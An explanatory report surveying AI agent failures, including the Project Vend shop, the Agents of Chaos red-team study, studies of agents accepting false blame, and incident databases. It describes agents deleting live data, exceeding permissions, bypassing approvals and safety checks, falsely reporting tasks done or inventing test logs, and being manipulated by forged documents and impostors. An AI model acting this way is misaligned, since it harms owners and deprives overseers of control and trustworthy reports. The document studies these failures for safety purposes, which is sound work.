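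Eagerness to please probably explains only part of this behavior. Wu and colleagues used another model to sort the cases in which agents followed bad advice. In 54% to 89% of them, the agent had accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. The agent appealed to the user's authority in at most 10%. Many of these agents may have trusted the advice without trying to please anyone, as a new employee might trust a colleague's diagnosis of a broken printer.

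Adding a general warning about misleading advice to the agent's instructions had uneven results. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the warning eliminated the drop on Terminal-Bench but only reduced it from 10.5% to 9.3% on a set of real bug reports. Agents working on the bug reports could also protect themselves by testing their code. Even when ordered to follow the bad suggestions every time, they solved 50% to 61% of the tasks by running tests and correcting themselves. A shopkeeper has no such test to show that a discount was a mistake, and the customer who asked for it usually responds with thanks.

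### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also write to Andon Labs, whose staff stocked the fridge and secretly posed as the wholesalers.

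The customers were Anthropic employees, who at once tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it gave way on money. It handed out discount codes, let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. (Tungsten is a very dense metal, and one employee's joke order had started a fashion for such cubes.)

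One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It agreed as readily with people who wanted discounts as with the employee who questioned them, so the employee's good advice had no lasting effect.

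The shop lost the most money on metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices for them without looking up their cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's value, which fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large batch of the cubes, but gave no total for the loss.

Some of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with pleasing people. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind, which didn't please the customer or make any money. For a while it also told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests, but the company also blamed poor tools and a weak memory.

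### A supervisor that shared its weaknesses

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the shop's second phase, when the company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. It still had to go through a human to buy anything.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 25% discount on a $4 drink costs the shop $1, while a refund costs it the full $4, so Seymour may have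 replaced smaller concessions with larger ones.

The shop did start to make money, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic suspected this happened in spite of Seymour. Newer models, better tools and clearer instructions arrived over the same months, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from any one change.

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were enthusiastic until someone else pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. The agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night, congratulating each other in increasingly grand terms.

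A second model can still be a useful check, but Seymour discussed strategy with the agent it was supposed to restrain and read its arguments for being generous, which may be one reason it agreed so often. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, never sees the agent's explanations.

Anthropic found it more effective to make Claudius research a new product's price and delivery time before answering a customer who asked for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic now that it based them on research as well as the customer's wishes.

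But it didn't keep Claudius within its authority. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It offered $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When another employee objected, Claudius replied that the appointment would have needed Seymour's approval anyway.

### The Wall Street Journal's free PlayStation

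In November 2025 Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and described the result in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. Claudius was strict when only a few colleagues were in the chat, but became less strict after nearly 70 journalists joined.

One reporter persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, to declare a day when everything was free. Another employee then cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

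Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests. Then the first reporter presented forged documents in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's powers. Seymour accepted them after discussing them with Claudius, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its priorities as the conversations filled its context window, which is plausible because 70 people can produce a lot of text. Logan Graham of Anthropic added that this version had fewer safeguards than the Claude that customers use.

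The journalists were trying to break the system, so this was closer to an attack than an accident. But the forged documents wouldn't have fooled most human shopkeepers, who would have called someone to check before giving away the stock. Such an agent might also give a refund to an ordinary customer who forged nothing and only told a sad story about a broken laptop.

### Six assistants and twenty researchers

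Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents with much wider access in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six assistants with OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's email. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command, install programs and rewrite its own instructions. The assistants also had email accounts and joined group chats on Discord, where people other than their owners could talk to them.

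Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the assistants and tried to make them fail. The report describes eleven main cases, the last of which happened after the two weeks ended.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. A secret | An assistant disabled its own email program |
| 2. Requests from strangers | An assistant handed over a list of 124 emails |
| 3. Private data | An assistant forwarded a bank account number and a Social Security number |
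| 4. Endless work | Two assistants messaged each other for about an hour, and one started background programs with no end point |
| 5. Storage | An email server stopped working after it received too many large files |
| 6. Politics | The model's provider cut off answers on sensitive topics |
| 7. Guilt | An assistant erased names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat |
| 8. A false owner | An assistant obeyed an impostor and deleted its own memory files |
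| 9. Cooperation | One assistant taught another to download research papers |
| 10. Planted rules | An assistant removed people from the chat |
| 11. A false accusation | An assistant emailed a made-up warning about a named person to all its contacts |

Not all of these cases involve sycophancy. The sixth is about censorship, and the ninth went well. The second is the clearest example of assistants obeying people other than their owner. Two assistants listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who gave no good reason and had no connection to their owner's work. A third assistant supplied a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then the full text of nine of them.

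The assistants mainly refused requests that looked harmful. One declined to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. The same assistant refused to alter stored messages, and another refused to forge a sender's address, even after repeated attempts to persuade them. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They did not record every failed attempt, so the study can't show what share of such requests succeed.

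### The secret that survived

In the first case, Natalie Shapira asked an assistant called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash then mentioned in public that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Shapira asked it to delete the email containing the password.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It offered partial solutions, but Shapira kept pressing. Eventually it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone.

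The email was still in the mailbox, because the reset had affected only Ash's machine and the mail was stored by an outside company. The owner saw the email, and had to manually reinstall a program that had taken a long time to set up. "You broke my toy," he wrote. Ash could have suggested that Shapira change the password, which would have made the email harmless.

Ash was right to ask for confirmation before the drastic step. But an approval prompt protects the owner only if the owner answers it, and Ash asked the person who wanted the deletion instead of the owner, who would be harmed by it.

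The false report could also do harm, because someone who believes an email containing a real password is gone will keep using the password. Shapira and colleagues found several such reports, in which an assistant said a task was finished when the computer's state showed it was not.

In the seventh case, Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them. When one complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as too little, so Ash kept making larger ones. It erased names from its memory, showed the researcher what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It then refused to help people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The original complaint was fair, and removing the name from the post would have resolved most of it.

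### Did the agents want to please, or not know whom to obey?

Shapira and colleagues think that training towards helpfulness contributed to the seventh case. But they also trace much of what they saw to a simpler cause, the lack of a dependable record of who could give the assistants which orders. OpenClaw's instructions name an owner, but the model receives the owner's messages, strangers' messages and its own instructions all as text, and has no sure way to tell who wrote them. The assistants tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

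Some of the evidence supports this. Ash had been making concessions for more than an hour, but it stopped at once and stayed on the server when its owner told it that it did not have to leave. It could put its owner first when the owner was present. The researchers had also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An office worker who didn't know which of twenty strangers was the boss might also have tried to please all of them.

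Claudius had a similar problem. Its instructions were to make a profit, but they apparently set no limits on what customers could negotiate. A checkout system that rejected any price below cost would have saved most of the money lost on the cubes, whatever discounts the model agreed to.

A list of permissions would not have helped in Wu and colleagues' experiment, though, because the user was entitled to give the agents instructions and happened to be wrong. Nor does the lack of a list explain why Seymour usually granted Claudius's requests, since it had clear authority to refuse them. So both explanations are probably right, for different cases. A harness can enforce permissions to protect an owner from strangers, but an owner who tells an agent to delete the wrong folder needs the agent to object.

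### Blamed for work that was correct

An agent may also do damage when somebody wrongly blames it for a fault. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each task, the agent either completed a piece of work correctly or took over work that was already correct. It then came across a claim, in a message, a project file or elsewhere in its surroundings, that this work had caused a problem. The files contained good reasons to keep the work as it was, but the agent could not reach the system with the facts that would have settled the question. The right response was to change nothing and ask for more evidence.

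In one task, a manager blamed a fault on a website's security certificate, which lets visitors connect securely. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would cut off secure access, then removed it anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code and measured the damage by replaying later events, such as visitors connecting to the site. The table covers six of the models.

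| Model | Runs in which it accepted false blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The two Claude models damaged work more often than they accepted blame. In most of the runs where they did damage, they cited the evidence for leaving the work alone before they changed it. A test that graded only their replies would have made them look much safer than they were.

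The researchers designed these situations to be hard, so the percentages don't measure how often such damage happens in an ordinary office. Claude Fable 5 helped write the tasks, and this could have favoured other Claude models in ways that are difficult to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in OpenAI's own Codex, so the harness doesn't explain its poor result.

A written rule telling agents to present new evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% across two models and four harnesses. A harness that held back destructive tool calls until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time reduced it to 11.9%. The small difference between the instruction and the enforced check is surprising, given how Lemkin's code freeze failed.

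According to Mao and colleagues, earlier research on sycophancy graded what a model wrote but not any tool calls that followed. Their study and XYEval both date from September 2026, and neither includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But the results show that sycophancy was still common in models from the middle of 2026, and that it varied enormously from one model to another.

### What an agent's confession is worth

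The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS both wrote confessions, which newspapers quoted widely. Replit and Railway confirmed the deletions, but the confessions are weak evidence of why the agents did it.

The wording of an accusation can shape the answer. If a user writes, "You ignored my rules. Why?", a reply beginning "I ignored your rules because" fits the question better than one about a misleading error message, even if the error was the real cause of the deletion. Training on human approval adds to the problem, because an angry person is likely to prefer a full apology to a list of technical possibilities.

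The model also has no record of the calculation that produced the command. It can reread the earlier text, including its tool calls and sometimes its written reasoning, and infer a likely explanation, much as an outsider could. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a user's wrong suggestion as their own idea, so an agent's account can be wrong even about where a plan came from.

On April 1, 2025, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that it had no body. Claudius's notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius had invented both the meeting and the explanation, and Anthropic still didn't know what had caused the episode when it published its report.

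Newer models seem less likely to admit to mistakes they didn't make. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions in 2023, while Claude Opus 5 accepted false blame in under 9% of runs in 2026. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, and neither included the models used at Replit and PocketOS. A model that rarely accepts false blame may still give a false reason for something it did.

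Part of a confession can still be useful. An investigator with the logs could check which command the Replit agent said it had run, but nobody can check its statement that it had "panicked". People who believe an agent deleted a database because it panicked or broke its principles may write it sterner instructions. Reading the PocketOS tool calls would lead them to an access token in an unrelated file, which they could remove. To learn why the model chose to delete anything, an investigator could run the same task many times on a copy of the system, changing one detail at a time, and count how often the deletion happens.

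## What the cases share, and what large collections of incidents add

The best-known accidents happened in very different settings, but in most of them an agent had more access than its job required and took a drastic step towards an ordinary goal.

| Case | Task | Access held | Wrong step | Loss | Undone? | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, 2025 | Sell at a profit | Prices and discounts | Gave goods away | Part of the shop's money | No | Anthropic |
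| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app | Live database | Changed it during a freeze | Over 1,000 business contacts | Yes | Lemkin |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Fix a bug | An engineer's permissions | Deleted a live environment | 13 hours of a billing tool | Service returned | AWS customers in China |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Suggest emails to delete | The whole mailbox | Deleted without waiting | Hundreds of emails | Probably | Yue |
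| Davidov's photographs, February 2026 | Organise a desktop | Personal files | Deleted a folder while renaming | 15 years of photographs | Yes | The family |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Fix bugs in free software | A GitHub account and a blog | Published an attack | A volunteer's time and reputation | No | Shambaugh |
| Ash, February 2026 | Delete a stranger's secret | Its own machine | Reset the email program | The email setup | Yes, by hand | Ash's owner |
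| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | A token for the whole account | Deleted the live disk | Database and backups | Yes | Car rental firms and their customers |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Try out web pages | The live internet | Invented a witness | None known | Police could disregard it | Philadelphia police |
| Craig's project, September 2026 | Rebuild a test copy | The live project too | Followed junctions | 48,218 files | Not from a current backup | Craig |
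| Baude's notes, reported November 2026 | Renumber pages | Course files | Deleted them | A year of lecture notes | Yes | Baude |

Deletion is a normal part of repair and cleanup, so many of the wrong commands looked correct. Nobody who understood the consequences checked the harmful step in time.

Whether the owners got their data back depended mostly on luck or on a decision somebody had made years earlier. Railway happened to keep a second set of backups, and Dropbox happened to keep deleted files.

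Eleven cases that made the news are a poor guide to what usually happens. Most of the deleted data in the table was recovered, whereas Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the reports with a known outcome. Famous victims may get better help. Replit's chief executive replied publicly to Lemkin, and Crane was in touch with Railway's. A less prominent customer would probably have waited longer.

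### 547 failures from public bug reports

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for accidents that never made the news. They collected 16,586 issues, which are public problem reports on GitHub, from 13 AI projects including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547, excluding setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no harm.

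An issue could belong to several categories. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 issues (40.4%), destroyed something without permission in 134 (24.5%), and got around an access limit in 100 (18.3%). In 86 (15.7%), it claimed to have done or checked something with no sign that it had. A separate category covers 53 issues in which it also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. Al Hasan and Biswas call such claims "deception", but use the word to describe the output, without implying anything about intent.

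One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the live system failed to start. When the developer complained, the agent said it had reversed the change, but the change was still there. Lemkin's Replit agent also broke an instruction and then gave a false report.

Another agent was investigating why a web service had refused a request. It searched the developer's computer for login details, found secrets in an unrelated file and sent them out in a request of its own. The PocketOS agent had looked for a token in much the same way.

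Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 of the failures as high in severity, meaning recovery took a lot of manual work, and 150 as critical, meaning the harm was immediate and irreversible. Together these make up nearly 60% of the failures. Data was lost in 170 cases and money in 48. The true share of severe accidents is probably lower, since minor ones often go unreported.

Over 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems. That may only reflect what people use coding agents for, but failures in these two kinds of work were also more severe. About two thirds were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half in optimising code or in writing documentation, where a mistake usually breaks nothing else.

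### Why the agents failed, according to the reports

Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes, again with more than one allowed per failure.

| Contributing factor | What it means | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | The agent dropped a limit in favour of the main task | 244 | 44.6% |
| Security criticality blindness | It treated passwords or login code like any other file | 141 | 25.8% |
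| Agentic hallucination | It acted on a false picture of the system | 136 | 24.9% |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | It didn't check whether its setup suited the system | 134 | 24.5% |
| Reward exploitation | It hid an error instead of fixing the cause | 122 | 22.3% |
| Contextual retrieval failure | It lost track of earlier or current information | 105 | 19.2% |
| Safety guardrail over-triggering | It mistook harmless work for a violation | 15 | 2.7% |

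Neither randomness nor sycophancy is on the list. The absence of randomness means very little, because a bug report describes a single run, and nobody can tell from one run whether the agent would have followed the instruction in the next. Randomness is also compatible with the listed causes, since it may affect in which runs the agent drops an instruction.

The absence of sycophancy is more informative. In the largest category, agents did what their users had expressly forbidden, so sycophancy towards the user is unlikely to have caused most of these failures. It could still have contributed to some, particularly where an agent hid an error or announced a success that hadn't happened. It would also tend to go unreported, because many reports leave out the user's exact request, and a user whose own bad idea led to the damage may not recognise that or may not want to publish it.

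The causes are partly guesswork. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute dropped instructions to the model's attention mechanism, the part that determines how strongly each piece of text affects the next, but bug reports contain no measurements of it. For some cases they quote the agent's own confession, which is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier. They checked 15 failures and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, but that sample is too small to settle which is more often responsible.

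Reported failures in which the agent forgot or overrode something established earlier fell from a peak of 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Total reports did not fall in the same way. Forgetting made up about 16% of all category labels in October and 4% in December. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer context windows may explain the drop, but they couldn't confirm it because many reports don't name the model version. If Yue was right about compaction, the incident with her inbox shows that the problem still existed in February.

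### 695 incidents at two levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues used two public databases that mostly summarise press reports, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They define an agent much more broadly than most of the other studies. Their 695 incidents, from 2016 to 2026, include conversations with chatbots, voice assistants that played music at night, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

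The paper sorts the incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident can count towards several of them. It also distinguishes two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy the user takes part in each step, while at high autonomy the agent makes and carries out decisions between the points where a person gets involved.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
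| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users can't easily pause or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
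| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Users become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |
| **All incidents** | **453** | **242** |

All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy. Agents went beyond the request in about 38% of the incidents at each level. But people saw the failure too late to stop it in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of the others.

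When an AI system goes beyond a request, the consequences depend on whether it only produces output or also takes actions. A student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, but she could throw the picture away. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had never used the agent, from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place.

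Wang and colleagues argue from the overlap between the levels that reducing an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether one occurs. Their data don't fully support this, because finding every type at low autonomy doesn't show that failures are as frequent or as harmful there. They also concede that most incidents involved low autonomy when they defined the types, which made them less likely to find a type that occurs only at high autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old products and new ones.

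The collection is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues read 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 suitable incidents in the two databases. None of the 23 required a new type, so the list of types is probably more complete than the list of incidents.

Summaries can also preserve early mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, although the agent's commands had moved them to Gmail's trash. They also list Davidov's photographs as having disappeared but don't mention that he got them back. A database entry written in the week of an accident may never be updated to show that the data was later recovered.

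### The missing denominator

Neither collection can show how often agents do damage, because bug reports and news stories cover only some of the accidents and don't include the total number of tasks agents carried out.

Suppose one agent has a million users, 100 of whom report a lost file, and another has 10,000 users, 10 of whom report one. The first agent appears ten times as often in a collection of incidents, but only one in 10,000 of its users reported a loss, compared with one in 1,000 for the second. If both groups use their agents equally and are equally likely to report a loss, the second agent is more dangerous.

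Al Hasan and Biswas's reports are concentrated in a few popular tools, above all Claude Code, as expected when counting reports from its public issue page. Their monthly total of labels roughly doubled from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Agents may have become more dangerous that summer, or more people may have started using them. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk per task, so it is hard to accept their claim that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly" with autonomy.

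The count of accidents is also incomplete, because some users never notice the damage and companies often deal with accidents privately. One developer in the study discovered a needlessly expensive database only after six months, when the bill came to $2,400. If the project had ended after two months, the mistake might have gone unreported.

The collections are good evidence of what can go wrong, and reasonable evidence of which problems recur. But a company can't use them to estimate whether it will have one accident a week or one in ten years. Anthropic and OpenAI could make a much better estimate, because they have records of both harmful and harmless sessions. The databases would also need better entries for outsiders to learn from individual accidents. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since a person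 was last involved, or whether anybody could undo the result.

### Do newer models do less damage?

A developer that tests its own model knows how many runs there were, so it can calculate how often the model acts destructively, but only in situations the developer invented. These tests suggest that newer models are less destructive on a given task, but the improvement has not been steady.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a test in which the model takes over a half-finished job under time pressure. No human is available, and the job is hard to finish without side effects. Another model simulates the results of the tested model's commands, so no real system can be damaged. The tested model fails if it does something destructive or gives up before properly looking for a safe solution.

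Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and gave up too early in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives total failure rates of 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. These totals include runs where the model gave up too early, so destructive behaviour may not have fallen as steeply as the totals did.

A second test used real Claude Code sessions from inside Anthropic in which a model had destroyed something without permission. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose something destructive in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%, according to the same summary. These rates are high because a model had already done something destructive in every session, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary sessions.

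The replays also provide evidence about randomness, which the bug reports could not. Each model usually did something else when given a history that had originally led to a destructive action. Some of the sessions came from other models or earlier versions, which accounts for part of the difference. But the result is consistent with the idea that whether a risky situation ends in damage depends partly on chance.

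Later Claude models did not improve on everything. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic reported that the model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished tasks. But it was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and slightly worse on misaligned behaviour overall.

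When Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved working around safety checks or starting other agents with permission checks switched off. But a long task can take hundreds of responses, and up to 2% of tasks with 200 responses could contain an instance. Most instances would not cause any damage. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated tests have limited coverage of very long tasks, which people are least likely to be watching.

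OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.3-Codex* says that earlier Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered changes the user had made during the work. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. On a test of avoiding destructive actions, scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI.

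Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, lists deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. An executive lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up, and a developer lost a production database when the model, on its own initiative, ran "destructive integration tests". In June, OpenAI's system card for the model had warned about unauthorised destructive actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next major model was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees that this is an improvement but notes that Sol had been much worse than Anthropic's models. It also objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks. Everyday tasks are the right ones for testing accidents,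 but invented offices are more orderly than real ones.

A lower accident rate per task may not reduce the total number of accidents, because people may give a safer model more work. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it had come to use the more reliable model more broadly and often with less human involvement. A more capable model can also do more harm when it fails. An early version of Mythos Preview stopped everyone's tests when it was asked to stop one.

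### What each safeguard would have stopped

Neither Al Hasan and Biswas nor Wang and colleagues measured how much money or time safeguards take, but the cases show fairly well where each safeguard would have helped.

**Least privilege** would have prevented more of these accidents than any other measure. Lemkin, Yue, Baude and PocketOS all lost data, at least for a time, to agents that could have done their jobs without permission to delete it. Vaughan found that all the reported deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol happened when the model had full access and no sandbox. This is consistent with sandboxes working, but Vaughan doesn't know how many people used one.

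The drawback of least privilege is mostly inconvenience. Someone has to work out what each task needs, and an agent that lacks a permission at 2 a.m. stops until morning. Or it may look for another way in, as the PocketOS agent did, so owners also have to remove forgotten tokens. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent got out of its permitted folder and changed files in another project. Least privilege would have done little for Anthropic's shop, because the agent running it had to be able to set prices.

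**A separate test system** would have saved Lemkin's contacts, and Replit introduced one within days. Testing on saved web pages would likewise have kept the false tip from reaching the police. But a separate system costs money, and someone has to keep the two copies in sync. PocketOS and Craig both had test copies and still lost live data, through a token in PocketOS's case and junctions in Craig's. Before trusting a test copy, an owner should check whether anything in it can reach the original.

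**Delayed deletion** gives people time to notice a mistake. If the 48-hour delay already on Railway's dashboard had applied, Crane could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon. The delay would have to cover every way of deleting data, including the command line, where Craig's and Davidov's agents deleted files. Deleted files would take up storage until the delay ended, so the laptop owner who wanted to free up disk space would have to wait, and would be tempted to empty the bin by hand. A delay is also a problem for a company that has to erase a customer's data promptly. Kiro's outage would still have happened, because the service stops as soon as its environment is gone, but a preserved copy might have shortened it.

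**Backups that the agent can't reach** limit almost any loss of files, though they don't prevent accidents. They would have given Craig most of his project back and spared PocketOS a weekend of uncertainty. Changes made since the last copy are still lost, so the three-month-old backup at PocketOS was only partly useful. The owner also has to pay for the storage, and somebody has to practise restoring the files. Backups don't help with leaked passwords, and Al Hasan and Biswas found 44 failures in which an agent exposed secrets.

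**Approval for irreversible steps** is the best protection for outsiders. It could have stopped the post about Shambaugh and let the journalist refuse the egg purchase. A second reviewer might have raised questions before Kiro deleted a live environment. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check it, so the reviewer has to be someone else.

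People asked to approve every step stop reading the prompts, and each prompt halts the work until somebody answers, so prompts have to be rare. An agent that asked only about irreversible steps would seldom interrupt, but the harness would have to recognise those steps beforehand. That is difficult when a script hides the deletion, as it did in Craig's case.

**Spending limits** would have helped in few of the famous cases, but they are easy to set up. The developer with the $2,400 bill had asked Claude Code to set up a database on Microsoft's cloud service for 35 megabytes of data, about as much as a few dozen photographs. The agent chose one that cost $375 a month, though the whole project should have cost about $30. A limit of $50 a month would have blocked it on the first day. The limit has to block the purchase, because a warning email can go unread for six months too. It will also sometimes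 stop a legitimate job halfway, and someone will have to decide whether to raise it. In Anthropic's shop, a limit on purchases would have reduced the losses on metal cubes, but Claudius could still have given away the stock already in the fridge.
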